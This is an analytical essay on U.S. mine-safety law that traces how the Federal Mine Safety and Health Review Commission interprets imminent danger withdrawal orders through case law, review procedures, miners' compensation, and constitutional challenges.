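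The 1991 rule separates imminent dangers from significant and substantial violations mainly by time. A worn part that will probably injure someone in the coming year can make a violation significant and substantial, because that test also assumes that mining will continue. An imminent danger must threaten death or serious injury soon enough that miners have to leave before anyone fixes the hazard. The stricter test is justified because a company can receive an imminent danger order without a prior hearing and without having done anything wrong.

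A single hazard can meet both tests. In the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Blue Bayou Sand and Gravel, Inc* (1996), inspector Larry Slycord had stopped a loaded 22-ton truck at an Arkansas gravel pit in April 1993. The driver said the brakes did not work and he held the truck with its transmission. Slycord asked him to stop on nearly level ground. The brakes hissed, but the truck did not slow. Slycord wrote an imminent danger order and a citation for a significant and substantial violation.

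Judge Avram Weisberger rejected both findings and set the penalty at $50. The truck was slow, the road had little traffic, and Slycord had let the driver unload before parking, which Weisberger thought inconsistent with an imminent danger. The Commission reversed him on both. Some slopes in the pit were as steep as 10%, and the driver had to reverse downhill to a hopper beside a drop of 20 to 30 feet. If the transmission failed, he had no other way to stop. A plant operator stood near the hopper, construction workers were beside the road, and another haul truck was using the road. The Commission also thought it reasonable to unload the truck carefully so that someone could repair it.

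Blue Bayou said its truck had run for many months without brakes and had never had an accident, which was a better record than the scoops had. So past accidents cannot explain why the truck order survived and the scoop order didn't. A better explanation is that the scoop drivers had several ways to avoid a collision without seeing into the blind spot, while the truck driver depended entirely on his transmission. A transmission could also fail at any moment, although the Commission quoted its 1991 rule without estimating how soon this one might fail.

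A later case about brakes makes the line harder to defend. In May 2013, an inspector at a gravel mine in California watched a scraper, a machine that digs and carries earth, fail to stop on a steep slope with a load of about 70,000 pounds. A judge upheld his imminent danger order but found that the bad brakes were not a significant and substantial violation, because the driver could control the scraper with a device that slows the engine. A significant and substantial violation is supposed to be easier to prove than an imminent danger.

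In *Secretary of Labor v. Knife River Construction* (2016), Commissioners Jordan, Cohen and Nakamura affirmed the order by three votes to two. They saw no contradiction between the judge's rulings on the order and the violation, because he had assessed the order by what a reasonable inspector could have believed at the time and the violation by all the evidence at the hearing. They took no position on whether he was right about the violation. Commissioners Michael Young and William Althen dissented, citing the 1991 decision on the need to keep the two categories separate. They pointed out that the scraper descended at about two miles per hour and stopped at the bottom.

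The majority's explanation makes sense procedurally, since an inspector can be reasonable but mistaken, and hearings bring out facts he didn't know. But it means that the ranking of the two tests holds only for the hazard itself. When judges review an order and a citation for the same brakes, the order can pass the stricter test even though the citation fails the easier one.

### Hazards that take a long time to fix

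The 1991 rule replaced the statute's time limit, which is the time needed to abate the hazard, with "a short period of time". The two limits are nearly the same for a repair that takes an hour, but can be very different for one that takes months.

The earlier appeals court decisions in *Eastern*, *Freeman* and *Old Ben* set no such fixed limit. The 1991 commissioners acknowledged in a footnote that courts had refused to confine the power to immediate dangers, but replied that the Senate had still required imminence. That reply is fair if "a short period" can mean more than the next few minutes. It does not explain why the period should stay short when the repair is slow, and on that point the rule is narrower than the court decisions.

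According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Law Judge upholds citations issued by MSHA to California quarry*, a loader driver at a quarry on Catalina Island, off California, was digging out a pile of material beneath a highwall (an exposed rock face) with loose and overhanging rock. The wall was so high that the company, Connolly-Pacific, could not fix it promptly. In June 2014 the Commission upheld the imminent danger order without evidence that the rock was likely to hurt anyone within a short time.

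A year later, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission openly revised the rule in *Mill Branch Coal Corporation v. Secretary of Labor*. Pressure at an underground coal mine in Virginia was pushing up the floor, crumbling the walls and bending jacks built to hold 100 tons. Most of one escape route had shrunk from an average height of five feet to about three feet. Mining had stopped, but seven miners were still inside removing equipment. An MSHA engineer testified that the passages could close at an "indeterminate time", perhaps instantaneously. The company argued that there was no objective evidence that they would collapse within a short time.

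The Commission upheld the order in July 2015. In a footnote, it said proof of likely harm within a short time may be necessary in some cases but "is not necessary in all cases". Commissioner Robert Cohen wanted to drop the requirement altogether. He called it a departure from the earlier decisions and thought the 1991 commissioners had wrongly assumed that every hazard serious enough to clear a mine could be fixed quickly.

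Cohen's reading fits the words of the definition better, and it makes sense for a cliff or a failing mine, where nobody can say when the collapse will come. But the abatement period is a poor limit on its own. The longer a hazard takes to remove, the more likely it is to hurt someone first, so a modest hazard with a very slow repair could count as an imminent danger. Preventing that requires a separate test of urgency, and the other commissioners kept one by asking whether the danger requires miners to leave immediately.

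The Labor Department took up Cohen's argument in two cases about methane at an Alabama mine, contending that the "short period" rule conflicts with the statute. In September 2015, Young, Nakamura and Althen declined to decide the question in *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc* because the order was valid either way. Nakamura also declined to decide it in a companion decision of the same name, but Young and Althen dissented and defended the 1991 distinction. They quoted the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had recently called section 107(a) "an emergency blunderbuss, unsubtle and extreme". That court was comparing the power with the more flexible orders that inspectors can issue after accidents, and its remark did not settle how soon the harm must be likely.

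The *Mill Branch* footnote appears to be the latest change to the rule. It does not specify which cases still require proof that the harm is likely to occur soon.

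## Methane in an area nobody could enter: Island Creek Coal, 1993

In December 1990, inspectors at Island Creek Coal's VP-3 Mine in Vansant, Virginia, had to judge the danger from methane behind concrete walls, in a caved-in area that nobody could safely enter. They had less direct evidence than the inspector at Cottonwood, who could stand beside the scoops and measure what their drivers couldn't see. They twice ordered the entire mine cleared. In FMSHRC's *Island Creek v. SOL (MSHA) and UMWA* (1993), four commissioners ruled that MSHA had not proved either order reasonable.

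The suspected danger was methane, which can explode when it makes up between 5% and 15% of the air. Below that range there is too little gas to explode, and above it too little oxygen. VP-3 released about 20 million cubic feet of methane a day, 20 times the threshold for the most frequent spot inspections.

Island Creek used longwall mining, in which a machine cuts coal along a wide face and the roof collapses behind it. Miners call the collapsed area a gob. The South Gob at VP-3 covered 1.75 square miles and consisted of ten mined-out panels, each about 5,600 feet long. Air entered near the working face, picked up methane as it crossed the gob, and left through tunnels along the edge, called bleeder entries. Fans also drew gas up through boreholes. The company had blocked many of the tunnels between the gob and the bleeder entries with walls of plastered concrete block, called stoppings.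 It said the stoppings forced the air to cross the whole gob instead of leaving by the nearest exit.

Some explosive gas in a gob is normal. Methane seeps out of the coal and rock at close to 100% concentration and leaves the mine heavily diluted, so it has to pass through the explosive range. No federal standard limited methane inside a gob, but the Mine Act limited it to 2% where air from the gob joined another air current.

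### Readings from cracks in the walls

On December 5, 1990, inspector Arnold Carico ran his hand over the stoppings to feel for escaping air. When he found a crack, he put the tube of a methane detector into it and got a reading of 6.2%. He thought this might be a small pocket behind a single wall, so he tested two more sets of tunnels and got 8.3% and 7.6%. He concluded that tens of thousands of cubic feet of explosive gas lay behind the walls. At 11:25 a.m. he ordered everyone out of the mine, where 85 people were working underground. He also cited the company for breaking its ventilation plan.

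A second inspector, Claudy Scammell, tested the same walls the next day, found 3.6% methane or less and terminated the order. The only change was some fresh plaster, and he thought the gas had fallen because the mine was idle. On December 13 he got readings of up to 7.6% and ordered everyone out of the mine again. His order lasted until December 20, the second day of the hearing on the company's challenge.

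### Fuel, oxygen and a spark

In FMSHRC's *Island Creek Coal v. SOL (MSHA) and (UMWA)* (1991), Judge George Koutras set out the reasoning that an order like this requires. An explosion needs fuel, oxygen and a ready source of ignition. The inspectors had measured only the fuel, methane, and only at the cracks.

Koutras doubted that the readings proved there was a large body of gas. Carico had tested one wall in each of three groups of four. A company foreman got 3.5% when he held a detector a foot from the wall with the 8.3% reading. Donald Mitchell, the company's expert on mine fires, pointed out that methane rises and that these walls stood at one of the highest parts of the gob, so a high reading there might come from a thin layer under the roof. MSHA's expert, Jack Tisdale, thought the inspectors' method was "a bit crude" but more likely to understate the gas, because clean air from the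 bleeder side would mix into the sample. He also used the company's airflow figures to estimate that the tunnels behind the walls held about 9% methane.

Tisdale seems to have had the stronger argument, since his estimate did not depend on the cracks. Laboratory tests of three air samples from December 13 also showed more than 5% methane. Carico's samples from December 5 had been lost in the mail.

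The evidence on oxygen was weaker. Carico had not measured it, and he agreed that he could not tell from a methane reading alone whether a mixture was explosive. According to Mitchell, a shortage of oxygen also makes this kind of detector read too high, by about 0.2 percentage points of methane for each missing percentage point of oxygen.

The outcome depended on what could ignite the methane. Both inspectors mainly feared that rock falling inside the gob would strike a spark. Carico also mentioned welding, sparks from hammers on metal walls and a flame spreading from the working face. Koutras found no evidence that anyone was doing such work or was about to, and the face was thousands of feet away.

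The inspectors relied on the mine's history as evidence that falling rock could ignite the methane. Fires had broken out at VP-3 in 1972, 1975, 1983 and 1984. Investigators attributed the first two to sparks from falling sandstone that contained quartz, and a 1973 laboratory memo confirmed that such rock could ignite methane in a massive fall. But after 1975 the company drilled to locate this rock. It regarded longwall mining as safe where the rock was at least 25 feet above the immediate roof, and MSHA's later reports recorded no further ignitions from this source. Near the site of the 1984 fire, the drilling found no such rock within 50 feet of the coal. Mitchell, who had studied the mine since the early 1970s, thought the chance of a roof fall igniting the gas was now insignificant.

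Koutras decided that the early fires had happened too long ago to show a present hazard and that MSHA had since discounted roof falls as a cause. He called the inspectors' fear "speculative anticipation of a possible mine explosion" and vacated both orders in April 1991. He also vacated the citation because he found that air was flowing through the gob and carrying the methane out.

Koutras's reading of the 1984 report is open to question. Investigators could not identify the cause of that fire, but they named only two possible sources specific to this mine, an old fire rekindling and the quartz-bearing rock. They thought rekindling unlikely, so the rock remains a possible source, even if it was 50 feet up. Koutras also quoted the Seventh Circuit's old even-odds test, although the Senate had rejected the use of percentages in 1977. The commissioners said he had applied the appropriate analysis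 and did not comment on the quotation.

He left out another piece of evidence that favored the inspectors. Roy Farmer, the president of the union local, testified that he and the company had found more than 5% methane in the same way "numerous times", and that management had pulled the miners out. In the case of the plumber under the conveyor, the Commission had treated the company's own rule as evidence that everyone recognized the danger. Neither Koutras in his findings nor the commissioners discussed whether Island Creek's practice was the same kind of evidence.

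### How much the government has to prove

On appeal, the Secretary of Labor argued that MSHA had to show only that its inspectors "reasonably perceived" an imminent danger, not that one "actually" existed. The Secretary said the commissioners should therefore uphold the orders unless the inspectors had acted irrationally.

FMSHRC accepted part of this argument. It asked whether it was reasonable for an inspector to conclude that there was an imminent danger, so an order can stand even if there turns out to have been no danger. This is more lenient than some of Koutras's language, since he had written that the danger itself "must be proven". But the commissioners did not accept an inspector's own perception as enough. The government must show that the conclusion was more likely than not reasonable (a preponderance of the evidence). A judge should ask whether the inspector investigated as well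 as the circumstances allowed, and whether the facts he knew or could reasonably have found out supported the order. The commissioners took this test from Wyoming Fuel, their 1992 decision about another company.

This seems a sensible compromise. An inspector who has just found explosive gas cannot spend a week studying the mine while 85 people are underground. But if sincere fear were enough, a hearing would only establish what the inspector had been thinking. The test lets a judge expect a more thorough investigation from an inspector who has more time. Carico had a few hours and still failed to check the mine's recent inspection records, an omission he admitted. Scammell had a week between his visits. Island Creek's engineers surveyed the airflow through the gob on December 12, the day before his order, and Scammell conceded that he did not know how the gob was ventilated.

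The United Mine Workers of America, the miners' union, which had joined the case, argued instead that Koutras had placed an "impossible burden" on the government by expecting it to pinpoint an ignition source in a place nobody could enter. The union said a large body of explosive gas might ignite at any time, whatever the source of the spark.

This argument has some merit. Mitchell had testified that one could fill the hearing room with methane and there would be "no hazard as long as we don't flip a switch". But nobody can control when rock falls in a gob the way people in a room can control a switch. Farmer said that inspectors and miners used to enter this gob through adjustable doors to test the air, until the company sealed the doors. If lack of access counted against an order, operators would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

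However, the union overstated what Koutras had demanded. He wanted evidence that a rock fall in this gob could be expected to make a spark, but he did not require anyone to identify the exact rock that would fall. MSHA could have provided some of that evidence without going inside, for instance from drilling records or a geologist's examination of the roof.

The commissioners never answered the union directly. The government's lawyer had conceded that explosive methane in this gob would be an imminent danger only if there was also a significant source of ignition. So the commissioners affirmed Koutras on the narrow ground that substantial evidence supported his findings, and left open whether explosive methane could ever justify an order by itself. They added that if the Secretary thought gas in gobs was a hazard, he should consider writing a safety standard for it.

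### The opposite result five months later

The same four commissioners upheld two very similar orders that August, in FMSHRC's *VP-5 Mining Company v. SOL (MSHA)* (1993). The VP-5 mine also released more than 20 million cubic feet of methane a day and had a gob that nobody could enter. In March 1992, inspector Carl Duty tested the air in all 32 tunnels that connected the gob to the bleeder entries, about two feet from the stoppings. His highest readings were 4.2% on the first day and 5.2% on the second, well below Carico's. He normally found 3% to 3.5% there, and he inferred from the increase that explosive gas was building up along the edge of the gob.

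His evidence was better in other ways. Laboratory samples showed about 20% oxygen, enough for an explosion. They also showed a little ethane, a flammable gas that allows methane to ignite at concentrations below 5%. Clete Stephan, an ignition expert called by MSHA, testified that roof falls were highly likely along the edge of the gob and that sliding rock containing quartz could produce enough heat to ignite the mixture. Judge Gary Melick found this testimony undisputed and upheld the orders.

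The commissioners explained in a footnote that the evidence in the two cases was different. It was, but the rock was much the same, because both mines worked Pocahontas coal under sandstone. It is hard to believe that falling roof was a realistic source of ignition at one mine and a speculative one at the other. The results differed largely because Island Creek had brought a fire expert whom the judge believed, and the Commission defers to its judges on questions of fact. After VP-5, an inspector can infer an imminent danger from gas he measures outside the gob and the chance of a roof fall he cannot see, but whether his order is upheld may depend on which experts testify months later.

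### Why passing a legal limit is not enough

Carico and Scammell had measured gas in the explosive range. In an earlier case, MSHA argued that an inspector could order people out at a much lower concentration because the Mine Act requires them to leave. The 1969 and 1977 Acts require the operator to withdraw miners and cut off the power when air returning from a working section contains 1.5% methane or more.

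On June 12, 1990, a foreman at the Golden Eagle Mine in Colorado found more than 1.5% methane and immediately sent everyone out. Inspector Don Jordan arrived as a mechanic was going to switch off the power. He measured 1.7%, walked about 1,400 feet along the tunnel taking more readings, and issued an imminent danger order. He later testified that 1.5% was not an imminent danger in itself, but that he believed he had to issue an order whenever he found it.

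The Commission vacated Jordan's order on August 29, 1991, in a decision that Ezel's *Wyoming Fuel Company (FMSHRC WEST 90-238-R)* reprints. Congress had chosen 1.5% methane as a warning level because that much gas in the returning air suggests larger amounts may be collecting elsewhere. Jordan had checked and found no explosive mixture anywhere. The operator must clear the area at 1.5%, and an inspector can enforce that duty under section 104. An order under section 107(a) requires a finding of imminent danger, which Jordan had never made.

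Mining had stopped and the miners had already left, and the Commission also counted this as evidence against an imminent danger. That reason is weaker, because the Fourth Circuit had rejected the same argument in *Eastern*, but the low readings were a sufficient reason to vacate the order.

MSHA tried a fixed limit again, directing an inspector to issue an imminent danger order whenever methane passed 4.5% at certain measuring points in the gob of a mine owned by Cumberland Coal Resources. The Commission vacated the resulting orders in 2006 because the inspector had not investigated or made his own judgment, as Young and colleagues noted in 2015. MSHA's handbook still has an automatic rule for toxic air, but that is easier to defend because breathing such air is enough to hurt someone, while methane at 4.5% needs more gas and a spark to explode.

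The question the Commission left open in 1993 came up again in the 2015 case. An inspector at Jim Walter Resources' No. 7 Mine in Alabama had found more than 5% methane in a hole in the roof, about seven feet long and two feet deep, above a passage that miners used. The most likely source of a spark was a supply vehicle at least 200 feet away, which the company had taken out of service to fix an oil leak. Robert Cohen and Mary Lu Jordan, who had represented the union in the Island Creek case and now chaired the Commission, wanted to hold that explosive methane anywhere miners work or travel is enough for an order, without any search for an ignition source. They noted that Congress had described such sources as "always present" in coal mines.

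Michael Young and William Althen objected that this would leave the Commission nothing to review. They counted seven things that had to happen before the gas could explode, starting with someone putting the vehicle back into service, and pointed out that miners had cleared the gas within 20 minutes by moving a ventilation curtain. Patrick Nakamura, the fifth commissioner, voted to uphold the order because he thought it was reasonable to expect the vehicle to return. He also noted that the reading had gone off the detector's scale, so the inspector couldn't know how much gas was in the hole. The Commission upheld the order by three votes to two, but only two commissioners supported the broader rule.

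Jordan and Cohen's rule is more persuasive for a working area than it would have been for the South Gob. Miners bring vehicles, cables and tools with them, so an inspector can reasonably assume that something will eventually make a spark. This is weaker evidence that the spark would come before someone moved a curtain.

### A practice that no inspector had seen

An inspector may also have to rely on what miners tell him. Ezel's *Jim Walter Resources, Inc. (FMSHRC SE 95-404-R)* reprints a judge's 1995 ruling on an order based entirely on such reports. The order concerned another of the company's Alabama mines, No. 4, where hydraulic shields held up the roof along the longwall. When a shield got stuck, miners would wedge a timber under its canopy to lift the base so that the shield could move forward.

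At about 11 p.m. on August 1, 1995, a miner called MSHA supervisor Kenneth Ely to complain that people were steadying these timbers by hand while the shields moved, where rock could fall on them. Ely reached the mine at about 1:30 a.m. He and other inspectors interviewed miners on the night shift, and he asked a manager to stop the practice in the meantime. At 6:55 a.m., after 10 or 12 interviews, MSHA issued an imminent danger order against using timbers this way.

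Three miners described the practice at the hearing, and their testimony was essentially uncontradicted. Some of them had jammed the shield's controls in position with pliers or rocks. One timber had bumped a man on the shoulder, and another had hit a man's leg. Judge Avram Weisberger accepted that all this was hazardous but dismissed the order. He noted that no inspector had observed an imminent danger and that Ely had given no specific facts to show why a serious injury was about to happen. Miners had used timbers since 1979, and MSHA had no evidence that anyone had been seriously hurt as a result. Its records listed 14 injuries on longwall faces but connected none of them with the timbers.

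His second reason is stronger, because the Commission had required since 1991 that a danger be impending, and 16 years without a known serious injury made that difficult to show. The lack of an MSHA eyewitness matters much less when the people who did the work have described it under oath. If an inspector always had to see the practice himself, the miners' right to demand an inspection would do little for them at night or on a remote section. Weisberger did not require that in every case, and his ruling bound only the parties.

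In its 2025 handbook, MSHA likewise does not require an inspector to see a miner exposed to the danger, but it does not explain how to establish that a hazard exists when the inspector cannot see it. For that, an inspector has to rely on the Island Creek test. The miners' accounts in Alabama were good evidence of what they were doing, but the inspector still needed facts showing that this would soon kill or seriously injure someone.

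## Review after the order: hearings, due process and lost pay

An operator that thinks an inspector lacked such facts can challenge the order, but must obey it in the meantime. Section 107(e) of the Mine Act gives the operator 30 days from notification to apply to the Commission. A representative of the miners has the same right and can also challenge a decision to modify or terminate an order, so a union that believes MSHA let people back in too early can ask the Commission to reinstate the order.

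The U.S. Code requires the Commission to offer a hearing "forthwith" and to do whatever is necessary to speed up the case. An administrative law judge hears the witnesses and then affirms, modifies, terminates or vacates the order. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review that decision, but they don't have to. The next stage is a federal appeals court.

Neither the Commission nor a court may grant temporary relief. A company that wants its miners back at work before the ruling has to remove the danger or persuade MSHA to modify or terminate the order, which its inspectors can do at any time.

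### Quick hearings and slow decisions

Utah Power & Light and Island Creek got a hearing within two weeks of their first order but waited more than a year for a final decision. National Lime and Stone, an Ohio company, missed the 30-day deadline and waited more than seven months to learn whether it could have a hearing.

| | Utah Power & Light | Island Creek | National Lime and Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
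| Order | July 12, 1990 | December 5 and 13, 1990 | April 14, 2025 |
| Hearing began | July 19, 1990 | December 19, 1990 | None yet in January 2026 |
| Order ended | September 7, 1990 | December 6 and 20, 1990 | Not given in the Commission's ruling |
| Judge's ruling | Upheld, 1990 | Vacated, April 1991 | None yet in January 2026 |
| Commission's ruling | Vacated, October 31, 1991 | Vacatur affirmed, March 3, 1993 | Late challenge allowed, January 2026 |
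| Time from the end of the last order to the Commission's ruling | Almost 14 months | More than 26 months | Unknown |

No ruling put anyone back to work in either of the finished cases. Utah Power & Light lost before its judge and got its scoops back by modifying them. Island Creek won, but the ruling came months after its second order had ended.

FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. National Lime and Stone Company* concerns a company that nearly lost its right to a hearing because it misunderstood the procedure. National Lime had asked for a conference about a citation and two orders, one of them an imminent danger order, and thought this request counted as a legal challenge. On May 22, 2025, eight days after the deadline, it learned that imminent danger orders need a separate application. The next day it asked the Commission to reopen the matter.

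The Secretary did not object, and three commissioners let the company go ahead because it had acted in good faith and corrected its mistake quickly. They relied on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b), which lets courts reopen final judgments for reasons such as an honest mistake. Commissioner Moshe Marvit dissented, arguing that Congress never gave the Commission power to reopen final orders under section 105(a), and that a court rule could not supply it.

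Section 105(a) makes an uncontested penalty final, and section 107 has no equivalent wording, so Marvit's argument fits this case poorly. The 30-day limit in section 107(e) would have given him a better basis. The majority was also careless in directing the Secretary to petition for a penalty, because an imminent danger order cannot carry one. Perhaps the commissioners had the citation in mind.

### What a company gains by winning late

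Vacating an order that has already ended does not bring back lost production. Section 107(e) lets the Commission vacate or change an order but does not provide for damages. There is no fine to refund either. Utah Power & Light mainly gained a precedent, which would have made it hard for MSHA to stop similar scoops on the same evidence again.

A win can still matter for a company's record and for any claim by its miners for lost wages. It matters least to a company whose order lasted an hour, so such a company may not bother to apply for review.

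It is hard to tell how often operators contest these orders or get them vacated. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reports about 2,400 new Commission cases in 2025, but that total covers disputes of every kind. Published decisions don't give a reliable rate either, because companies have more reason to fight orders that are expensive or doubtful.

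### Who pays while the mine is closed

The operator bears the cost of lost production, and section 111 of the Mine Act also makes it pay some of the miners who cannot work. Ezel's *Local Union 2333 v. Ranger Fuel Corporation* reprints the section along with the Commission's 1990 decision on how it applies to imminent danger orders. The payments depend on the shift and on whether the company broke a safety standard:

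- Miners on shift when the inspector issues the order get full pay for the rest of that shift.
- If the order is still in force at the next shift, those miners get up to four hours' pay.
- If the order closed the mine because the company failed to comply with a safety standard, all the idled miners get their lost wages for up to a week. The company pays after an opportunity for a hearing, once the order is final.
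- If the company disobeys the order, the miners it should have withdrawn get full pay on top of their wages for the work they did. This continues until the company complies or the order ends.

The company owes the first two payments even if the Commission later vacates the order. After that, it owes more only if it was at fault. If it broke no standard, miners on the third shift get nothing under section 111. This is fair to the company but hard on the miners, who were not at fault either. It could also make a miner hesitate to report a danger, such as a loosening roof, that would take a week to repair.

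Ranger Fuel ran the Beckley No. 2 Mine in West Virginia. On May 29, 1986, inspector William Uhl heard a large roof fall in the mine's gob and then measured more than 5% methane. At 11:30 a.m. he issued an imminent danger order, and the company withdrew everyone who was underground. It paid the day shift for the remaining four and a half hours and paid the evening shift as well.

The next day, Ranger asked MSHA to let miners return to other parts of the mine. MSHA refused because it had found explosive gas the previous evening and did not know how far the gas extended. On the evening of May 31, MSHA modified the order so that work could resume in the west and north. The rest of the order ended on June 4, after Ranger installed more ventilation controls.

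Uhl's order did not allege a violation, but on June 3 MSHA cited Ranger for inadequate ventilation of the gob, after a laboratory found 5.56% methane in an air sample from the first day. Ranger challenged neither the order nor the citation. In August the United Mine Workers claimed wages for the miners who had missed work on May 30 and 31. About ten days after receiving the claim, Ranger paid the $213 penalty for the citation, and so lost its chance to dispute the violation.

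Ranger then argued in the wage case that there had been no imminent danger. On the afternoon of the order, its safety supervisor had found no more than 3% methane in the places he sampled, and 4% with a probe pushed into the gob. The Commission held that it was too late to raise this. An operator can challenge an imminent danger order only under section 107(e), and an uncontested order counts as valid when miners claim their pay. The Commission also upheld the judge's finding that poor ventilation had contributed to the danger, and awarded interest.

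The best reason for this rule is that the Secretary is not a party to a wage case. If the company could reopen the argument there, the miners would have to defend an order they didn't write.

Ranger's complaint about the deadlines was reasonable, though. An operator has 30 days to contest an order, while miners have 90 days to claim wages, so the operator may have to start a case before it knows whether anyone will make a claim. The Commission acknowledged that this could cause "practical complications". Ranger itself had little excuse, since it received the citation with more than three weeks left to contest the order. But the rule gives other companies a reason to challenge any order that keeps miners out for more than a day, even after the order has ended.

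If the Commission vacated an order, miners could not use it to claim up to a week's wages, but the company still owed them the shift pay. Island Creek's second order had lasted a week, which may explain why the company kept fighting after its mine reopened.

### A Commission without a quorum

The Commission has five seats and needs three members to decide appeals. It lost its quorum in August 2018, when two members' terms expired (National Law Review, *Mine Safety Commission Loses Quorum to Decide Cases*, 2018). In June 2025, it had exactly three members: Mary Lu Jordan, Timothy Baker and Marvit. The Senate confirmed a fourth, Marco Rajkovich, that October.

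In May 2026 the Trump administration fired Marvit, closed the Commission's Pittsburgh office and dismissed other staff, including an administrative law judge. Bloomberg Government reported that the Commission would lose its quorum in August, when Jordan's and Baker's terms expired. The Commission issued two decisions on August 19, then posted a notice on its news page that it would resume reviewing cases once it had a quorum again (FMSHRC, 2026).

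The judges can hold hearings when the Commission lacks a quorum, so an operator can still complete the first stage of review. But if Utah Power & Light had lost before its judge during such a period, the Commission could not have reversed the decision.

Gaps in government funding also interrupted review. FMSHRC shut its judges' office for 43 days from October 1, 2025. During another gap the following February, FMSHRC's *Lapse in Appropriations* (2026) limited work to mine emergencies and disputes where delay would significantly endanger life or property. FMSHRC might still have heard a challenge to an order that was keeping a mine closed, but probably not a challenge to an order that had already ended.

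Marvit's dismissal also raises doubts about the Commission's independence. Under the Mine Act, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and In These Times' *Trump's Latest Target* found no official accusation of any of these against Marvit. According to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since ended such protections at independent agencies. If that ruling covers the Commission, the president can fire without cause the people who review his own Labor Department's orders. Operators have to obey an order before they can contest it, so they have good reason to want a more independent reviewer.

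### Why an inspector can act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which ordinarily means a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* explained in 1981 why closing a mine can be an exception. That case concerned the law on the environmental and public dangers of surface mining, not the Mine Act, but inspectors had a similar power to stop work at once. The argument had five steps:

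1. Stopping work deprives a company of a significant property interest, so it normally has a right to some kind of hearing beforehand.
2. The government may act first in an emergency, and protecting public health and safety is one of the oldest reasons for doing so.
3. Mining can create such emergencies. Congress had in mind the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a coal waste dam in West Virginia collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.
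4. The law must give officials specific criteria. Under this one, a danger was imminent if a rational person would not expose himself to it for the time needed to fix it.
5. The company must get a prompt hearing afterwards and then be able to go to court.

A federal judge in Virginia had found the criteria too subjective. One company had suffered heavy losses from three closure orders that it later got overturned. The justices thought these reversals proved that the review procedure worked. They added that a pattern of abuse might be a different matter, but three mistaken orders did not establish one.

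This answer is only partly convincing. The reversals showed that someone was checking the inspectors' work, but they did not make up for the company's losses. The Court accepted that result because only property was at stake, while a delay could lead to deaths.

In a case reprinted by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, operators had also used the Virginia judge's ruling to argue that the Mine Act's withdrawal orders violated due process because no hearing came first. They lost their main legal authority when the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

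However, the surface mining law had safeguards that section 107 lacks. A company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A closure order also expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. *Hodel* therefore supports closing a mine before a hearing, but it does not settle whether Congress can forbid temporary relief.

Two earlier cases under the 1969 coal law leave the same question open. In *Lucas v. Morton* (1973), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, strip mine operators objected to orders that could close a mine when they missed a deadline for correcting a violation. One dispute concerned rollover protection for a power shovel. Lucas Coal had also received an imminent danger order, which the Interior Department later vacated. But the operators accepted that inspectors could close a mine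 when danger was imminent, so the court did not need to decide that point. It upheld the rest of the procedure because the Secretary could extend a deadline until after a hearing.

Charles Sink and his son ran an underground mine that produced at most 20 to 30 tons of coal a day. In November 1974 an inspector issued four withdrawal orders, none of them for imminent danger. Sink asked the Interior Department to review the orders, but five days later he went to court without first asking the department to suspend them. A district judge blocked the orders. The Fourth Circuit's *Charles Sink, Appellee, v. Rogers Morton, Secretary of the Interior, Appellant* (1975) reversed that ruling because due process requires a hearing at some point, but not necessarily before the closure. But the appeals court also relied on Sink's right to request a temporary stay, which a company under an imminent danger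 order does not have.

The ban on temporary relief would probably survive a challenge. A judge who suspended an order before hearing the evidence might send miners back to a real danger, and the hearings in 1990 came quickly. The ban is harder to defend when an order lasts for weeks after the hearing, as the order on the scoops did, because by then a judge has heard the evidence from both sides.

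### Why an inspector needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies to business premises as well as homes. In July 1978 a mine inspector went to the quarries of Waukesha Lime and Stone in Wisconsin to see whether the company had corrected 25 violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to get a warrant.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Dewey et al* (1981) upheld mine inspections without a warrant. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that a business owner can expect less privacy than someone at home. Congress may allow inspections without warrants if it has good reason to think that requiring them would hinder enforcement, and if the law makes inspections regular enough that owners know to expect them. Mining was among the most dangerous industries, and an operator with advance warning could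 easily hide a hazard.

Marshall thought the Mine Act's fixed schedule and published standards could take the place of a warrant, because they limited an inspector's choice of whom to search and what to look for. Three years earlier, the Court had required warrants under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covered nearly all businesses and let officials decide which ones to visit. The Mine Act also forbids inspectors to force their way in. The Secretary must seek an injunction instead, and the operator can then ask the judge to protect trade secrets or other private matters.

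Justice Potter Stewart dissented. Earlier exceptions, for liquor and gun dealers, had rested on the idea that people who enter a closely regulated trade consent to inspection. Quarries had existed since the country's founding but came under federal safety inspection only in 1966, so many owners could not have consented in this way. Stewart feared that Congress could now avoid the Fourth Amendment by calling one industry after another dangerous and regulating it heavily.

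Stewart was right that the majority had largely abandoned the idea of consent. But Marshall argued well that if only a long history of regulation could justify these inspections, Congress could never authorize them for a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power. The schedule and the limits on inspectors seem a better test than how long the government has been inspecting.

### Whether field officials hold too much power

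Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints "officers" of the United States, meaning officials who hold significant federal authority, with the Senate's consent. Congress can let a department head appoint lower-ranking officers. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that FMSHRC's administrative law judges had been invalidly appointed.

American Tripoli, a Missouri company accused of firing a miner for talking to an inspector, brought a broader challenge to the Commission. Guillén (2026), in *Challenge to mine safety commission fizzles on procedural grounds*, reported that the case ended in August 2026 without a ruling because of procedural errors. The challenge was part of a wider campaign against agency tribunals, which opponents say exercise powers reserved for the courts.

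In July 2025 MSHA proposed to stop its District Managers from adding requirements to individual mines' plans for roof support, ventilation and training, partly because of concerns about the Appointments Clause. MSHA's *Roof Control Plan Approval Criteria* (2025) suggests that the existing rule may give the managers more regulatory authority than the Clause allows, and that it may also exceed the Mine Act and bypass the public comment required for new regulations. MSHA's *Training and Retraining of Miners* (2025) makes the same argument about training programs.

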